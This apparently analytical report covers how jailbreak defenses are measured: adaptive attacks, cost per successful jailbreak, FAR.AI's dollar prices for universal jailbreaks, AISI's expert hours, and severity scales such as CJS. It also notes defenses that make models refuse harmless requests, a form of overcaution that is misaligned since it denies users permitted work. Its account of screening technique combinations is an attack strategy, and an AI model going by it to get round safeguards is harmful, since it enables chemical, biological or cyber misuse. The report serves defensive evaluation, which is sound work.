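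Jailbreak defenses can't easily copy this success. Software can check an answer for a known password or refuse to send a payment, but no simple rule picks out dangerous chemistry in free text. A jailbreak defense therefore usually depends on a model's judgment, which makes adaptive testing more important. Such defenses can still hold up, since two of the four leading models FAR.AI tested withstood its adaptive attacks.

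### Access that real attackers lack

The search program saw the detectors' confidence scores, and the reinforcement learning attacker read how each defense worked, but a stranger using a chatbot has neither kind of information. Nasr and colleagues defend this access with a long-standing principle of cryptography, that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows its design. The competition results are a more direct answer, because competitors weren't told which model they were attacking or whether it had a defense, and they still beat every challenge.

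Attackers can also practice on a system they control. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) took malicious web pages that had worked in at least two of three runs against one openly available model and tested them, unchanged, on two others. The pages succeeded more than 80% of the time in all 42 combinations of model, defense and type of agent. This rate excludes pages that fell short on the first model, and all three models are small, so the rate against a well-guarded commercial system could be much lower.

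The objection is still partly valid for products that ban accounts, because a developer might notice a user who sent 800 attempts at the same forbidden request. But successful searches usually ended early, after a median of 13 to 110 queries depending on the model and defense. ENISA's practice of scoring an attack both with and without the evaluator's special access would work well here.

### Results that depend on the tester

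Tramèr and colleagues say that adaptive attacks can't be automated, and that no single strategy would have beaten all 13 of their targets. If so, a defense's score depends partly on who attacked it. Attacks in the 2026 work on task alignment succeeded up to 50% of the time against a group of defenses including PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, while those by Nasr and colleagues succeeded 71%, 89% and 96% of the time against the same three, respectively. The models and budgets also differed, so the attackers' skill explains only part of the gap, and nobody knows how much.

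Even a careful tester can miss a weakness in a defense. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026), which concerns attacks that reconstruct private training data, describes a team that tried several changes to an attack one at a time. The team missed a weakness that appeared only when two of the changes were combined.

Testers also cannot easily borrow tools from more skilled testers. Kurakin and colleagues report that most teams keep their adaptive attackers private for fear of misuse. The only public attacker they could reproduce broke 2 of 80 scenarios, and a version of their own broke 6 of 80 within 25 queries.

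Nasr and colleagues don't deny any of this, but they argue that a working attack proves a weakness no matter who finds it, while a failed attack shows only that this tester didn't succeed. An unskilled tester can therefore overestimate a defense but not underestimate it, so readers should treat the success rate of adaptive attacks as a minimum. They also recommend using human experts alongside programs, and telling those experts about every defense in the system.

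## The case for reporting what a jailbreak costs in hours or dollars

Two defenses can both fail an adaptive test even though one took far more work to break. Nasr and colleagues set that difference aside because they wanted to know whether each defense works at all. Other researchers think the amount of work is the main thing to report. They argue that no safeguard stops everyone, but a good one makes misuse take so much time or money that most attackers give up, so developers should publish how much it takes.

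In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) take the idea of measuring a jailbreak's cost from older work in computer security, where engineers rate a system by its work factor, the computing effort needed to breach it. They imagine asking two models for a defamatory article about a public figure. One complies at once, while the other refuses nine times and complies on the tenth. With ten attempts, both have an attack success rate of 100%. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that defenders should aim to raise the cost enough to deter realistic attackers, and shouldn't expect perfect robustness.

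Common Criteria also grades effort, but in points whose values are set by convention. Hours, dollars and queries are easier to compare with the resources a real attacker has.

### Cost per successful jailbreak

The simplest measure divides what the attacker spent by how often it worked:

cost per success = average budget spent on each request ÷ ASR

If an attacker averages ten attempts per request and succeeds on 20% of requests, each success takes an average of 10 ÷ 0.20 = 50 attempts. The number of requests cancels out, so testing more requests makes the figure steadier without systematically raising or lowering it.

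Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, use this measure to compare a defended model with the same model undefended:

cost multiplier = cost per success with the defense ÷ cost per success without it

Their defense trains a small open model to assess where a conversation is heading before it answers each message. They tested it against seven attacks that spread a harmful request over several messages, and the multiplier ranged from 3.1 to 122. For the attack with the multiplier of 122, the ASR fell from 86.7% to 1.7%, a factor of 51. The remaining factor of about 2.4 comes from the attacker making more attempts per request.

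A multiplier that high changes a lot with one more or one fewer success. The test had 120 requests, so an ASR of 1.7% means two successes. The multiplier would have been about 81 with three successes and about 244 with one. Anyone who publishes a cost per success should therefore also publish the number of successes.

The multiplier has no units, which is convenient because Miah and colleagues count effort in conversation turns for some attacks and in attempts or rounds of refinement for others. But it can't show which attack takes the least effort against the defended model, and an attacker would want that one. An attack that takes ten times as much effort as before may still take less total effort than one that takes three times as much as before.

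A developer can also raise the multiplier by making the model refuse more. Miah and colleagues trained a variant of their defense with a simpler objective and without examples of harmless requests on sensitive subjects. The variant cut one attack's success rate from 90.8% to 0.8%, which implies a multiplier of at least 113, compared with 6.4 for the final version. It also refused 36.7% of the harmless prompts in one test set, while the final version refused 7.0%. Cost figures, like attack success rates, therefore need to be reported with a false refusal rate.

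Researchers disagree about which kind of effort to count. *Fair ASR* (2026) argues for giving every attack the same number of calls to the target model, because many comparisons keep each attack's original search settings, which gives the attacks different budgets. Ehghaghi and colleagues count computation instead, since some calls can require far more of it than others. A single step of their most compute-intensive attack evaluates 128 candidate prompts on the target.

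One study plots the share of requests broken against the computation spent, then finds the amount needed for half the requests to succeed. Moving from the smallest to the largest of three Qwen2.5 models raised that amount 20-fold for a compute-intensive attack, but only 2.8-fold for one that used less computation. An attacker free to choose would use the second attack, so the largest model took about 2.8 times as much computation to break. Some of that increase doesn't reflect resistance, because a larger model needs more computation to produce any answer.

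A measure of computation doesn't change with hardware or contract prices, but calculating it requires the model's size, which developers of closed models seldom publish. Calls and dollars are therefore more practical for testing commercial products.

### A discount that never exceeds a fifth

Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, count calls for another reason: each extra call gives the developer's monitoring another chance to notice the attack. They keep the ASR but give a slow success less credit than a fast one:

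score of a success = 1 − c × (K ÷ N)²

K is the number of extra calls after the first, N is the limit on extra calls, and c sets the size of the penalty. Failures score zero, and the step-discounted ASR is the average score over all requests. Menon and Cheng set c at 0.2.

At that setting, a success on the first call scores 1, a success halfway through the budget scores 0.95, and a success that uses the whole budget scores 0.8. The discounted ASR is therefore always at least 80% of the ordinary ASR. An attack that breaks every request on its last permitted call would score 80% and outrank an attack that breaks 79% of requests on the first call. Someone who cares about how much time or money an attack takes would almost certainly worry more about the fast attack.

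The paper's own data show the effect of the cap. For one of its attacks, the ASRs on three models were 17%, 31% and 60%, and the discounted scores were 13.6%, 24.8% and 48%. Each discounted score is exactly 80% of the ASR because the attack used its full budget of 20 rounds every time. Readers could calculate these scores from the ASR and the budget, so the discounted column adds no information here. At one call per round, the attack would take about 118, 65 and 33 calls per success, which at least describes what an attacker would have to do.

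Another problem is that K ÷ N is a share of each attack's own limit. A success loses a fifth of its score whether it uses 20 extra calls out of 20 or 250 out of 250. If the tester raised the limit on the shorter attack to 200, a success after the same 20 calls would lose only 0.2%. A tester could fix this by using one limit for every attack and a larger c, but choosing c would still mean judging how much a call matters. Menon and Cheng recommend also publishing the ordinary ASR, which makes the problem less serious.

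### FAR.AI's price for a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, went further in July 2026 and put dollar prices on breaking four leading commercial models. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 techniques, mostly from published papers, public code and online communities. They usually wrote their own versions because developers tend to block exact copies. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways. The team drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose another 500.

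The tests covered five harm domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Each domain had 72 requests. Half asked for specific technical content without stating a purpose, and half were openly harmful. Timm and colleagues called a combination universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in any one domain, a lower threshold than the ten out of ten in Anthropic's reward program.

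Running all 1,500 combinations on all 360 requests would have taken 540,000 tests per model, so the team screened them in stages, separately for each model and domain:

| Stage | Requests in each domain | Success rate needed to go on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 50% |
| 2 | 24 new ones | 50% |
| 3 | All 72 | 75%, which counts as universal |

The results split the four models into two groups:

| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
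|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert choices | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Average cost of each one found at random | $58 | $278 | None found | None found |

The dollar figures are the team's total spending on the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. For Grok 4.5, the team spent roughly $3,650 and found 63, or about $58 each. The total includes API fees (what companies charge for access to their models through software) but not wages. The figures apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit.

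The expert's results are more worrying than the prices. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations of techniques were universal, compared with only 6.3% of random combinations. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. The expert used the same public techniques and didn't tailor the choices to either model. Most of the difference came from knowing which techniques tend to work and leaving out the rest.

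FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, overstates what $58 bought. It says that sum was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain tested. By Timm and colleagues' count, however, neither search found a universal jailbreak for biology in that model, and the jailbreaks found by random search tended to work in a single domain.

FAR.AI also used the tests to define a pass mark, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet version 1.0, a model's safeguards must prevent any known or easily discovered version of these attacks from reliably producing usable help in the domains covered. A model that fails has a weakness that safeguards other companies already use, and that have been publicly described, could have prevented. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed. Timm and colleagues recommend that developers monitor the model's reasoning and internal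 activity, filter inputs and outputs independently, and test combinations of attacks as well as single ones. They don't treat meeting the standard as proof that a model is secure.

### "Smart" and "blind" attackers

An attacker needs only one universal jailbreak, and the $58 average counts 20 variations on a single idea as 20 finds. Timm and colleagues therefore built a second model, in an appendix, of what it would cost to find the first one:

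cost ≈ price per try × tries per combination × combinations examined × duplicate factor

The duplicate factor is 1 if the successful combinations are all different and rises as they become variations on one technique. Ten variations on one technique amount to a single weakness, so the factor raises the estimated difficulty of finding them above that of finding ten separate weaknesses.

Both of the attackers in this model take combinations in random order and stop at the first one they can confirm. The "smart" attacker tries each combination on eight requests, drops it unless at least four succeed, and tests the survivors on 103 requests in all. The "blind" attacker runs the full 103 on everything. A sample of 103 gives an 80% chance of recognizing a combination that truly works 85% of the time, and at most a 5% chance of accepting one that works only 75% of the time. For the smart attacker,

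tries per combination = 8 + s × (103 − 8)

where s is the share of combinations that survive the first eight tries.

Suppose each try costs 10 cents, 5% of combinations survive the screen, one in 50 is universal, and the duplicate factor is 1.5. The smart attacker makes about 12.75 tries per combination and expects to spend 0.10 × 12.75 × 50 × 1.5, or about $96. The blind attacker expects to spend about $770. FAR.AI's estimates show gaps of a similar size:

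| Domain | Grok 4.5, smart | Grok 4.5, blind | Gemini 3.1 Pro, smart | Gemini 3.1 Pro, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |
| Biological | None found | None found | None found | None found |

The "smart" attacker never learns from a failure and doesn't know which techniques work best. It saves only by abandoning bad combinations early, so a real expert could probably do much better.

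Both calculations rank the models in the same order, but they rank the domains differently. By the simple average, cyber was the cheapest domain in which to break Grok 4.5, at $24, but in the smart attacker's column it is the most expensive of the four domains that broke. A company deciding which safeguard to repair first would reach opposite conclusions depending on the measure it used, even though both measures come from the same tests.

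The dollar amounts also depend on the assumptions. When Timm and colleagues varied the size of the first screen from one request to 30, the median price across domains ranged from $122 to $323 for Grok 4.5 and from $285 to $979 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Grok stayed cheaper throughout, so the comparison between the models is more reliable than either price.

### Jailbreaks that FAR.AI's test could not find

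FAR.AI used no adaptive attacks because running them across so many requests would have cost too much. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks can work especially well against the best-defended models, where static attacks stop making progress. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood a broad range of static attacks, and FAR.AI's lower bounds of about $14,000 on the cost of jailbreaking them apply only to attacks of that kind.

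The automated evaluator probably also missed some successes. Timm and colleagues compared it with human labels on 600 responses and found that it wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the true jailbreaks. If it missed the same share of every combination's successes, a combination would need to work on about 98% of requests to reach the required 75% on average (0.75 ÷ 0.764).

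The problem is worst in biology, where the evaluator missed a third of the true jailbreaks. At that rate, even a combination that worked on every request would average 67% and usually fall short of the bar. This may partly explain why the results show no universal jailbreak for biology against Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. It can't be the whole explanation, because ten of the expert's combinations reached the bar in biology against the older Grok 4.3. The misses must fall more heavily on some combinations than on others. Still, an evaluator that misses far more jailbreaks than it wrongly flags will tend to overstate the hours or dollars needed to break a model.

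### Hours to a universal jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, reports how long its experts take to break a model's safeguards. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two models released six months apart. The experts broke the older model's safeguards against biological misuse in ten minutes, using a weakness that was already public. For the newer model, they needed more than seven hours and a new attack. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

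By then, AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. Unlike FAR.AI, AISI counts a jailbreak as universal only if the answers it extracts are about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

The time needed for a jailbreak varies as much within a single model as it does between models. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by the leader of AISI's red team, reports that jailbreaking one model took about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful requests. Across recent models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. A company that published only its time for biology would make its defenses against other harmful requests look much stronger than they are.

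AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for cyber requests to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied for the test, including tasks that the model carries out over many steps. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also gives about six hours for what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot. OpenAI updated its safeguards after the jailbreak, but AISI could not verify the final version.

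FAR.AI tested GPT-5.5 slightly later, in the week of June 29, and found no universal jailbreak with any of its 1,500 combinations. OpenAI's updates may have fixed the vulnerability, or a few hours of expert work on one target may find what a large static search cannot. Either way, a reader who saw only FAR.AI's result would not learn that experts had recently jailbroken the same model in an afternoon.

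Anthropic's reward program drew about 3,000 hours of attacks without producing a universal jailbreak, but its 183 participants averaged only about 16 hours each, and many presumably spent their first hours trying the same things. That isn't the same test as 3,000 hours from one skilled team. Davies reports that AISI found a number of attacks while working with Anthropic on its classifiers, and that the two then worked together to fix them.

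The one universal jailbreak that Anthropic recognized in its public demonstration took at most a week to find, because the demonstration lasted no longer than that. Anthropic has used the classifiers in its products since May 2025. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in its static tests of two later Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5.

Davies calls time to jailbreak a "pretty rough metric", partly, it seems, because attackers keep improving. AISI's team has had years of practice, and Davies describes attackers developing more sophisticated methods each time defenders make progress. An unchanged safeguard might therefore take seven hours to break one year and two the next. For the same reason, the rise from ten minutes to seven hours may understate how much the safeguards improved.

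### Prices, wages and luck

Another weakness of dollar figures is that they depend on what companies charge. If the price of using a model halves, so does the estimated cost of breaking it, even though its safeguards haven't changed. FAR.AI's formula also takes the price per try from the target's own rates, so a developer could double its measured robustness by doubling its prices. Testers can avoid this problem by publishing the number of calls, the amount of text the model processed, the date, and the price they paid, so that readers can recalculate the cost.

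The larger omission is labor. FAR.AI counts API charges and leaves out the people, while AISI counts expert hours and leaves out the computing. Six hours of an expert's time at, say, $200 an hour comes to $1,200, several times the API bill for most of the smart attacker's searches. Building a toolkit of 67 techniques takes much longer, although an attacker would pay for it only once. A fuller cost would be

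total cost = hours × hourly wage + API and computing charges + cost of replacing banned accounts

with each part also given separately, because a student with free evenings and a criminal group that pays its staff face different prices for the same attack.

A high cost also deters only attackers who have no cheaper alternative. Making Claude Fable 5 more expensive to jailbreak, for example, does little to stop someone who can get the same help from Grok 4.5. The cost matters most when the better-defended model can do something that models cheaper to jailbreak can't.

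Averages also don't show how many attackers get lucky and succeed early. In one of Miah and colleagues' tests, a single-message attack on their defended model used an average of 8.0 attempts per request, out of a maximum of ten. It succeeded on 38.3% of requests, or about once every 21 attempts, but on 11.7% of requests it succeeded within three attempts. If every dollar spent on Grok 4.5 had the same chance of turning up a universal jailbreak, an average of $58 would mean that half of attackers succeed within about $40 and one in six within $10. With thousands of potential attackers, the early successes matter more than the average, so testers should also publish how many attacks succeeded within a tenth or a quarter of the average attempts, hours or dollars.

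## The case for rating how serious each jailbreak is

A success rate counts every jailbreak equally, whether it gets a model to point out a software flaw that every scanner already detects or to plan a new kind of attack on a power grid. The cost of finding a jailbreak doesn't show how serious it is either, because one that costs $58 to find may give an attacker nothing new. Some security specialists therefore want testers to rate the harm each jailbreak makes possible and to stop treating the number of jailbreaks as the main result.

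Advocates of severity ratings usually start by assuming that no developer will ever stop every jailbreak. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites a June 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt. If some jailbreaks always remain, developers have to decide which to fix first, and governments which justify intervention.

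### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A dispute in June 2026 showed what can happen without an agreed way to make those decisions. On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, for defensive security work.

On June 12, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials that researchers had bypassed Fable 5's guardrails, according to PBS. The same day, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that the US had never before used export controls to restrict an AI model.

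The Trump administration and Anthropic described the same jailbreak very differently. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports the administration's account that Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that opened up the full cyberattack abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic said officials had given it only "verbal evidence of a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", and that the vulnerabilities in the demonstration were minor, already known, and within reach of other public models. In *‘It’s not a jailbreak’* (Ma, 2026), the head of one cybersecurity company said the research was for defense.

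Reporters weren't sure which jailbreak had caused the order. SiliconANGLE (2026) linked the order to separate work by AISI, whose red team leader, Davies, had announced "substantial progress" toward a universal jailbreak of Fable 5.

Politico's *White House Works With Anthropic on AI Model Security Rules* (2026) reported that by June 18 the White House and Anthropic were working on a shared way to assess severity and guide government intervention. According to a summary in Shopifreaks' *Anthropic and the White House move from standoff* (2026), the benchmarks would cover how far a jailbreak got past the safeguards, what capabilities it exposed and its real-world consequences.

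On June 26, the government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent two weeks with Anthropic ensuring the model's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier it retrained to block the technique also flags more harmless requests during routine coding.

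This dispute was over how much the technique helped an attacker. An attack success rate couldn't have settled it, because nobody denied that the technique worked.

### Anthropic's severity scale

Shortly after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If "several" means five, one critical jailbreak is as serious as 125 low ones, so a simple count of jailbreaks would be almost useless.

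The rater scores each jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | Lowest scores | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Existing tools can do the same | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on | A single vulnerability | Many targets and types of attack |
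| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and skill it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder who keeps it secret | Already public |

Knowledge of hacking affects the capability gain score, while skill in using language models affects ease of weaponization. If a jailbroken model produces a lot of plausible but wrong output and only a hacking expert can pick out what works, the capability gain score goes down.

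The rater scores capability gain first. If it is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. Otherwise the rater adds up the four scores, and the total determines a provisional level. The rater can then raise that level but can't lower it. Anthropic's reasons for raising it include that no one can block the technique soon, or that the technique becomes much worse when combined with other unfixed jailbreaks.

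The expected harm from a jailbreak is the chance that somebody uses it multiplied by the damage they would do. Adding scores can capture this because adding on a logarithmic scale is equivalent to multiplying. If a point on any axis stood for a threefold difference, a jailbreak that was three times as damaging as another but a third as likely to reach attackers would correctly get the same total, since the expected harm would be the same. However, Anthropic describes the scale as logarithmic only "in spirit", and offers no evidence that a point of discoverability is worth the same as a point of capability gain.

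The total can also hide how much worse a jailbreak could become. Suppose every axis runs from 0 to 4, as capability gain does. A jailbreak that gives expert help with a wide range of attacks, but is secret and very hard to use, scores 4 + 4 + 0 + 0 = 8. One that gives slight help with a single vulnerability, takes a few tries and is on a public forum might score 1 + 0 + 3 + 4 = 8. If the first leaks, its total rises to 12, while the second is already public and can hardly get worse. A rater could use discretion to raise the first jailbreak's rating, but publishing all four scores would be safer.

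### The same jailbreak in 2021 and today

To illustrate capability gain, Anthropic imagines a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a vulnerability in a logging component used by a huge number of programs. In December 2021, when the vulnerability became public, the jailbreak would have been serious, assuming no other tool could have found the flaw. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same model behavior gives zero capability gain and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

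Finding only Log4Shell would score zero for breadth at either date, which seems too lenient for a flaw in so much of the world's software. Anthropic allows for this, since one of its reasons for raising a level is that a narrow technique has produced a new, hard-to-find critical vulnerability in widely used software.

The same comparison applies to the Amazon jailbreak. In Anthropic's tests, weaker models including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tried could do that too, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. On those results, the capability gain is zero. If the administration was right that the technique gave access to the full abilities of Mythos 5, the score would be at or near the top.

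So the scale would have made much of the dispute testable, but with a harder test than the one Anthropic described. Weaker models also succeeded on Amazon's examples, which shows that those examples were easy. Learning whether the technique could do more would require trying it on problems that only Mythos 5 can solve. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos 5, but the comparisons it published cover only the examples in the report.

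### Older scales and a newer one

Anthropic took the idea from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams have used for nearly two decades to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. The nonprofit FIRST owns CVSS, and version 4.0 covers both how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw and how much damage would follow, as Intigriti explains.

CVSS gave the industry a common way to describe severity, but organizations also used it to decide what to repair first, and it worked badly for that. A severity score doesn't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected machine is reachable. Resilient Cyber cites research that found choosing repairs by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, has since replaced its CVSS-based repair deadlines with a decision method that considers more of the circumstances.

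Jailbreak ratings could fail in the same way. The same technique may do little damage in a customer service chatbot but could be disastrous in an agent that controls a company's servers. CJS rates the technique and leaves whoever deployed the model to account for that context. Resilient Cyber expects most organizations to skip this step, as they did with CVSS.

0DIN, which runs a bug bounty for AI models, already had a jailbreak score before the Fable 5 dispute. It borrows from CVSS too, but 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives weight to factors that CJS leaves out, including how many models and companies a technique affects and its "retargetability", or how flexibly people can reuse it, which is closer to Anthropic's breadth. 0DIN also measures how much forbidden content a jailbreak produces, on a scale from 0 to 100, and feeds this into an overall score from 0 to 10. *JEF Framework Expansion*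 (Thal, 2026) extends the score well beyond cybersecurity, with modules for illicit drugs, chemical and biological threats, genetic manipulation and copyright.

The two systems can give very different scores to the same jailbreak. A technique that gets ten companies' models to provide a complete but widely published drug recipe would score high on 0DIN's measures of content and reach. It would score zero by Anthropic's logic, because anyone could find the recipe elsewhere. 0DIN's score is more useful for judging how badly the safeguards failed, while Anthropic's is more useful for judging how much the failure matters.

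In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating system, also in the style of CVSS. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026). These criteria closely resemble three of Anthropic's axes. The proposals differ more clearly in their backing, since the Forum is an industry-supported nonprofit whose members include OpenAI, which Anthropic had not named among the partners for its own draft.

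### Easy attacks raise severity and lower attack potential

Two of Anthropic's axes, capability gain and breadth, concern consequences. The other two concern effort, which Common Criteria also measures in its table of attack potential, but the scales run in opposite directions. If anyone can carry out an attack in five minutes, its severity rating goes up, but it gets almost no points for attack potential. Readers could easily confuse the two scales because both have a level called "High". A safeguard is doing well if the easiest successful attack needs High attack potential, but badly if a jailbreak has High severity.

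The two scales also measure different things, so they can rank the same jailbreaks in opposite order. In the earlier example, the novice's jailbreak scored 1 point for attack potential and the specialist team's scored 26. Suppose the novice gets textbook material and the team gets expert help with many kinds of attack. Under Common Criteria, the novice's jailbreak makes the safeguard fail at every level, but the safeguard would pass at the highest level if the team's jailbreak were the only one found. Under CJS, the novice's jailbreak is only informational and the team's is more serious.

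Common Criteria evaluators can mostly ignore the consequences of an attack because the company states in advance which assets its product protects, and an attack succeeds only if it reaches one of them. For example, a bank card's secret key is either safe or exposed. A language model's safeguards protect information ranging from the trivial to the catastrophic, and developers also block some harmless material as a precaution. A score for how much effort a jailbreak takes therefore needs a severity rating beside it, or at least a rule that only jailbreaks above a stated severity count.

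### Who should do the rating

Developers have reasons to rate their own failures as minor. Adam Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers before release. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, he complains that the companies listen to reports but dispute their severity and decide alone when to update their safeguards. An article in Resilient Cyber compares a scale owned by AI companies to software vendors scoring their own vulnerabilities. Its author would prefer a neutral owner such as OWASP, a security nonprofit, but is a founding member of OWASP's project to develop a broader AI scoring system called AIVSS.

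Anthropic's handling of Fable 5 gives some support to this worry. On June 30 the company classed every jailbreak reported by then as minor, meaning that each had reached only material blocked out of caution. Yet Davies had said that AISI drew "malicious responses" to single questions within hours, and CNAS notes that AISI extended its jailbreak to longer agent tasks within days. These accounts could both be true if the responses were malicious but of little use. Outsiders can't tell whether that is the case without seeing a score for AISI's jailbreak and the evidence behind it.

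Outsiders can check the most important score if they suspect a company has rated a jailbreak too low. Anyone with the details of the jailbreak can give the same task to weaker models and see whether they manage it. This is a better safeguard than the draft's rule that a rater can't lower the level after adding up the scores, since a company that wants a lower level can get around that rule by giving lower scores in the first place.

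CNAS would give the job to the government. Under its proposal, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, would work with the National Security Agency to reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on models from across the industry and rate it on four axes:

- Universality is the range of requests it works on.
- Depth is whether it works for a single question, a conversation or a long task that the model carries out as an agent.
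- Unlocks are the capabilities it releases, and how dangerous they are.
- Diffusion is how many people can obtain or reproduce it.

Depth is a useful addition because a model that carries out an attack over many steps is more dangerous than one that answers a question about it, and none of Anthropic's axes measures this directly. But the government isn't a neutral judge either. The senior official who spoke to Fox Business blamed the export controls on both the flaw and Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding, and people close to the company disputed that account of the calls. If officials were mainly reacting to the company's behavior, an agreed severity score might not have prevented the suspension.

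Smartcard evaluation offers a compromise. An independent laboratory proposes the score, the company can challenge it, and a certification body decides.

### Ratings that fall without a repair

Anthropic measures capability gain against the tools available at the time, so a jailbreak's severity can fall even when the developer has not improved the safeguard and the world is no safer. For example, every cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 would become less severe as soon as another company released a free model with equally strong hacking skills.

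The Frontier Model Forum expects this kind of change, noting that a cyber capability that is advanced today may later become ordinary defensive practice. Its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) also calls the choice of baseline for comparison an open question.

Supporters of Anthropic's axis can reasonably reply that its baseline is meant to move. A company deciding what to fix first needs to know how much danger a jailbreak adds now, and blocking help that attackers can get elsewhere mostly inconveniences defenders. This argument is persuasive for setting priorities but less so for judging a safeguard, because the developer meant to block the request and failed.

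A shared scale should count a rival model toward the baseline only if it gives the same help without a jailbreak. Otherwise, if one technique breaks ten companies' models, each company could point to the other nine and claim that its own model adds nothing. Anthropic used the right comparison when it said that other models could find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report without a bypass. Each rating also needs a date and a list of the tools used for comparison, so that readers can later tell whether it fell because the company fixed the flaw or because other tools began offering the same help.

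### One rating leaves the rest uncounted

A severity rating describes one known jailbreak. It doesn't show how many others remain or how long the next one would take to find. Anthropic's new classifier blocks Amazon's technique, but that doesn't make the next technique any less likely to work. In Franco's study, the adaptive search alone succeeded on 477 requests against Fable 5, and one rating couldn't describe them all.

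Supporters can answer that they never meant severity ratings to measure a whole defense. CVSS doesn't estimate how many undiscovered flaws a program has, but security teams still find it useful to know which known flaw is worst. This becomes a problem when a company offers a low rating as evidence that its safeguards are strong. Fable 5's safeguards may well have been strong, as CAISI agreed after testing them, but the fact that Amazon's examples were harmless couldn't have shown that.

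Companies can still use severity ratings alongside success rates. Alder and Birch, the two invented companies, each blocked 95% of attacks, and twenty attacks succeeded against each. A rater would treat the fifteen attacks on Birch that shared one technique as a single jailbreak with high breadth, leaving at most six jailbreaks to rate. Alder's twenty would mostly be rated CJS-0. The two companies could then publish how many distinct techniques testers found at each level, which is far more informative than 95%. However, rating could take a lot of work for a weak model. FAR.AI's expert found 385 universal combinations against Grok 4.5, and a rater would have to decide how many of those were the same jailbreak before rating any.

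## Can attacker effort be graded consistently?

A severity rating doesn't show how hard a jailbreak was to find, so people who rely on a safeguard also need a measure of attacker effort. An effort grade is worth publishing only if two competent testers would give the same attack nearly the same grade. If one laboratory scores a jailbreak at 12 points and another scores it at 18, a company can improve its result by changing laboratories.

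### How smartcard laboratories calibrate their ratings

Smartcard evaluators have an expert group for this, the JIL Hardware Attacks Subgroup (JHAS), which includes certification bodies, laboratories and card makers. As Azouaoui, Bellizia and colleagues explain in *A Systematic Appraisal of Side Channel Evaluation Strategies*, the group maintains the points table for smartcards and a confidential list of attacks that evaluators must try.

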